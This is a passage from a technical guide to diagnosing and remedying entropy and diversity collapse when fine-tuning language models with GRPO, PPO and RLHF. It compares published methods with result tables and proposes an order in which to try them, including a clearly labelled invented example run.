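Chen, Shi and colleagues vary the limits with each token's probability, giving rare tokens more room than common ones. One of their schedules uses a wide upper limit to raise entropy in the first half of training and a wide lower limit to reduce it in the second half. Its six published scores averaged 56.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 51.4% for GRPO. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was less than one point. The schedule also depends on the planned length of the run, so it is awkward to introduce halfway through.

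Clip-Cov and KL-Cov act on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. A token's contribution is

$$c_t=\big(\log\pi(y_t)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(\hat A_t-\bar A\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. Clip-Cov discards the updates for a small random selection of high-covariance tokens, while KL-Cov keeps the updates but adds a KL penalty on such tokens. Neither can restore a learning signal when every answer in a group earns the same reward, as the crashed Clip-Cov run showed.

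Jin and colleagues' method reduces the weight of all tokens with positive advantages. The weight stays between 0 and 1, falling by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2 nats and rising by 0.05 otherwise. Entropy ended at 0.19 nats, and average accuracy was 45.7%.

### Comparing the token-level remedies

verl's *Recipe* (2025), the page that documents Cui and colleagues' code, gives average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks:

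| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These averages differ from the plain means of the seven published scores. At 7B, Clip-Cov has a higher plain mean than KL-Cov (41.7 versus 41.1), while at 32B KL-Cov is higher on both measures. KL-Cov's largest gains at 32B were about 15 points on each of the two small AIME tests.

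Three later studies compared some of the same remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows how each remedy's score differs from its study's own GRPO baseline, in percentage points. The benchmarks differ between studies, and the last column uses unweighted averages of six published scores.

| Remedy | Jin and colleagues | Hao and colleagues | Chen, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed entropy bonus | – | +0.3 | −1.0 |
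| Adaptive entropy bonus | +0.4 | – | – |
| Clip-Higher | −1.0 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.0 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| KL-Cov | −1.5 | +0.2 | – |
| Entropy-shaped advantage | +0.5 | +0.9 | – |

Clip-Cov has the best record here, but its gains are small. In all three studies, the largest gain came from a method the researchers introduced themselves, which is a reason to wait for independent tests. It isn't clear that larger models benefit more. Cui and colleagues' results suggest they do, but on Qwen2.5-14B, Hao and colleagues measured 41.2% for Clip-Cov and 42.9% for GRPO.

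The case for these remedies is stronger when users can sample repeatedly. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, pass@64 was 71.3% with GRPO, 73.8% with Clip-Higher, 74.4% with KL-Cov and 75.8% with Clip-Cov.

A remedy's effects outside mathematics are hard to predict. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Clip-Cov scored below GRPO in Jin and colleagues' study (7.9% against 12.4%) but above it in Chen, Shi and colleagues' (19.8% against 15.8%). In the latter study, Clip-Cov scored almost 10 points below GRPO on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A team that trains on one kind of prompt should therefore test a remedy on other kinds before adopting it.

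The method in the last row of the table gives larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions to encourage exploration. Hao and colleagues found that once entropy began to fall, it fell faster with this method than under ordinary GRPO. Updates change entropy most at positions where it is already high, so enlarging the updates there amplifies whichever trend is under way. Jin and colleagues also found slightly deeper collapse with this method, at 0.017 nats compared with 0.018. Average accuracy rose in both studies, so a team that watched only accuracy could conclude that the method had fixed the collapse.

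Hao and colleagues' own method, STEER, gives smaller weights to updates that they expect to change entropy most in either direction. The weight is

$$w=\exp\!\left(-a\,\frac{|\Omega|}{\max|\Omega|}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ is the predicted entropy change and the maximum is over the batch. They chose $a$ so that the smallest weight was 0.7. STEER beat GRPO by 4.4 points in the same comparison and kept entropy steady even when they removed almost all clipping. They tested it only with verifiable rewards.

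### Rewarding different answers

When a model's complete answers become similar, rewarding variety directly suits the problem better than raising token entropy. Several methods that reward variety are also supported by evidence from training with learned preference rewards.

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), introduced by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes the pairs that DPO learns from. The policy generates many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then picks the most unusual answer near the top of the score range as the preferred one and the least unusual answer near the bottom as the rejected one.

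A threshold $\rho$ sets the size of both groups. If scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and $\rho=30\%$, the top group contains answers scoring at least 0.17, and the bottom group contains those scoring at most 0.13. At 0%, the method simply chooses the best and worst answers. At 50%, every answer belongs to one of the groups, so a mediocre but unusual answer can become the preferred one.

With a learned reward model and $\rho=30\%$, keyword lists for stories contained 74.6% more unique words than with DPO, but the quality score was 6.4% lower. When a separate model turned the keywords into full stories, raising $\rho$ to 50% gave the most variety but made quality worse than in the original model's stories. The diversity measures here mostly count words, so they don't show how much the plots varied.

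In a separate test with a rule-based reward, the policy wrote random character descriptions. Before training, an average of 24% of attributes, such as names and cities, were unique. This share fell to 9% after training with DPO on fresh samples, but rose to 54% after training with DivPO instead. DivPO can't be used directly in PPO, but a team could apply it to the pairs it collects for a DPO stage.

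Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put diversity into the reward for online reinforcement learning. Their method, DARLING, uses a classifier to judge whether two answers to a prompt mean the same thing. It multiplies each answer's quality score by a diversity score based on the share of the other answers that differ from it:

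$$r'(y_i)=r(y_i)\times\frac{\#\{j\ne i:\ y_j\text{ differs from }y_i\}}{G-1},$$

where $G$ is the number of sampled answers. The published version also rescales the diversity score to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose six of eight stories use the same plot and score 1.0, while the other two have plots of their own and score 0.8. The common stories keep 2/7 of their reward, or 0.29, and the unusual ones keep all of theirs. The update therefore favours the rarer plots until the common one becomes less dominant.

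The researchers trained Llama models on 10,000 real chat prompts with a learned reward model and eight answers per prompt. They counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench and had GPT-4o judge quality on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares different models' answers to the same instructions.

| Model | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
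| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

This is some of the most relevant evidence for a team running RLHF because it shows that ordinary GRPO with a learned reward can sharply narrow answers, and that a different reward can avoid this while improving quality. However, the training classifier and NoveltyBench's classifier were trained on the same human annotations, so the diversity gains may partly reflect optimisation for the benchmark. Separate judges measured the quality gains.

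Multiplying reward by diversity can also favor bad answers. In the story example, if one of the two unusual stories scored only 0.3, it would keep its full reward and rank above a common story whose score was reduced from 1.0 to 0.29. Training a learned reward model fixes only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but changes the products. A team should fix the zero point and scale of its reward before combining it with diversity, and check that unusual answers remain acceptable.

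Slocum and colleagues' approach is to give separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty. With weight $\alpha$ on entropy and $\beta$ on the reference model's log-probabilities, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}=\Big[\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\Big]^{\beta/\alpha}.$$

The expression in brackets is the ordinary RLHF optimum before normalisation. Raising $\alpha$ above $\beta therefore flattens that optimum, as sampling whole answers at a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ would. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.3$, a 55% majority among annotators becomes a 66% preference in the policy instead of 88%. But an answer a million times less likely than a good one becomes only 100 times less likely, and there may be a great many such answers.

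CaPPO, the PPO variant from *Escaping Policy Contraction*, is also more relevant to RLHF than the clipping remedies because its tests used preference data. The tests don't show which of its adjustments produced the gains.

### Changing the data or the checkpoint

Adding varied prompts can slow a collapse. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* trained small models on only 32 problems from medicine, physics or programming. Mixing in 1,000 randomly chosen general-knowledge questions noticeably slowed the loss of entropy on the original subject.

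To reduce the cost, the researchers ranked the general questions by

$$\big(1-2\,|a-\tfrac12|\big)\times h,$$

where $a$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct and $h$ is the average entropy of the 20% most uncertain tokens. A question with a 50% success rate gets the full value of $h$, and one with a success rate of 12.5% gets a quarter of it. The full method adds a reward for answers whose pattern of entropy resembles that of answers to the general questions.

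With 384 added questions, the full method raised Qwen3-4B's average programming score from 47.4% to 53.4%, above the 51.0% from training on 1,000 programming problems alone. In medicine it reached only 50.8%, below the 56.7% from training on 1,000 medical problems, so added variety did not fully replace relevant data.

The formula needs a program that can check answers. In RLHF, the spread of reward-model scores among answers to the same prompt could replace the success rate, but the spread can also be wide because the reward model is unreliable on that prompt. A few people should compare answers to high-spread prompts before the team gives those prompts more weight.

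If the supervised model was already narrow, changing PPO cannot restore much variety. Further supervised fine-tuning on data from more sources may restore it, as it did in the Olmo Instruct line. Teams running several feedback rounds can also add good answers from earlier policies, as Meta did.

When restarting a run, a team should choose a checkpoint from before diversity fell, even if a later one scores slightly higher. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or AppWorld, then trained the best checkpoint from that stage on the other task. Across three random seeds, policies first trained with GRPO learned poorly in the second stage. Those first trained with DAPO, and especially REPO, kept more entropy and learned better.

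Some teams periodically replace the reference model with the current policy so that the KL penalty does not hold back further learning. This makes sense when the policy has stopped improving but still gives varied answers. If the policy has collapsed, replacing the reference makes the penalty tie the policy to its narrow set of answers, so the team should keep the supervised model as the reference or switch to a more varied checkpoint. Raising $\beta$ may not help, since Kirk and colleagues found that it reduced variety.

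### Why sampling changes are only a partial remedy

Raising the sampling temperature gives users more variety without retraining, but it makes unlikely mistakes more common as well as unlikely good answers. Suppose the first token of a story determines its plot, and one plot is 1,000 times as likely as another. At a temperature of 1.5, the odds fall to 100 to 1, so the rarer plot still appears in only about 1% of stories.

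Suppose that at each later position, 10,000 unsuitable tokens share a total probability of 0.01%. At a temperature of 1, about 2% of 200-token stories contain at least one unsuitable token. At 1.5, the combined probability of these tokens rises to 4.4% per position, and almost every story contains one. Discarding the least likely tokens prevents this, but it also removes the rare plot.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that the quality of their character descriptions fell sharply at higher temperatures. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and found that retraining with DARLING gave a better combination of quality and variety than adjusting GRPO's temperature did.

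Asking for variety, such as eight different plots in one reply, can reveal alternatives that the policy rarely produces otherwise. This works less well if training has weakened the policy's ability to produce them on request, as in Dierking and colleagues' experiments. It also helps only users who know to ask. Raising the temperature or improving the prompt at the time of use does not change the samples PPO trains on, so the collapse can keep getting worse.

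### A sequence of attempted repairs

Verma's five search-agent runs (v1 to v5) show how a remedy for collapse can overshoot. Entropy first collapsed from 0.188 to 0.070 nats, as described earlier. The first fixes made it explode, and a later version held it steady. This is one author's account of small-scale experiments, so it is better evidence that both failures can happen in the same project than of which fix works best.

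*On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1* (2025) offers a possible reason why search agents are prone to entropy explosions. It found that the probability of correct answers can decline steadily while reward rises. As the policy becomes less confident, updates from wrong answers have more influence and reduce that probability further. Entropy then spikes, and very large gradients cause training to collapse. An entropy bonus would be the wrong correction for such a run because it would push entropy higher. Logging the average log-probability of correct answers can distinguish this failure from ordinary entropy collapse, in which correct answers usually become more likely.

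### Which remedies to try first

It makes sense to start with changes that don't alter the objective, because they take few resources to test and are easy to reverse. The order below is a judgement based on the resources each change needs and the evidence for it, since no study has tested the whole sequence.

| Order | Change | When it fits | Tested with a learned preference reward? | Evidence that it worked |
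|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute probability ratios in full precision | The software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits | No | Fewer tokens hit the upper clip, and entropy falls more slowly |
| 2 | Make fewer updates per batch | Entropy falls quickly and each batch gets several updates | No | Entropy falls more slowly for the same gain in quality |
| 3 | Add varied prompts and remove those that teach nothing | Reward spread is low on many prompts | No | More prompts have a useful spread, and held-out quality rises |
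| 4 | Adapt the upper clip or an entropy bonus to a target | Token entropy is falling without a gain in quality | Not in this adaptive form | Entropy stays near its target, and answer diversity or pass@k improves |
| 5 | Reward diversity, or choose more diverse preference pairs | Complete answers are converging | Yes | Acceptable answers become more varied, and people still prefer them |
| 6 | Retrain the supervised model on broader data | The policy was narrow before PPO began | No | The new supervised model is more varied before PPO starts |

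A team that already knows the cause can go straight to the matching row. For example, if token entropy is steady but every story has the same plot, the team has little reason to try row 4 before row 5.

To test a remedy, the team can start two or more short runs from the same healthy checkpoint, keeping one unchanged as a control and changing one setting in each of the others. All the runs need the same prompts, reward model and probe set. The control matters because some collapses depend on the random seed and may not recur even with no change in settings.

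Take the invented PPO run from the previous section, which the team rolled back to step 150. It continues three branches to step 250, with these invented results:

| Branch | Entropy (nats) | Vendi score | Acceptable answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at step 150 | 0.24 | 3.6 | 83% | 67% |
| Unchanged | 0.11 | 2.2 | 83% | 66% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.25 | 2.4 | 72% | 62% |
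| Diversity-aware reward | 0.16 | 3.5 | 82% | 68% |

The entropy bonus met its target but hardly improved the variety of good answers, and more answers failed the quality check. The diversity-aware reward preserved almost all the variety, although entropy fell by a third. Its win rate is not clearly different from the unchanged branch's, because each value has an interval of about ±4 points. The team should continue with the diversity-aware reward, have people read a sample of the unusual answers, and repeat the comparison with a second random seed before making it the default for later rounds.
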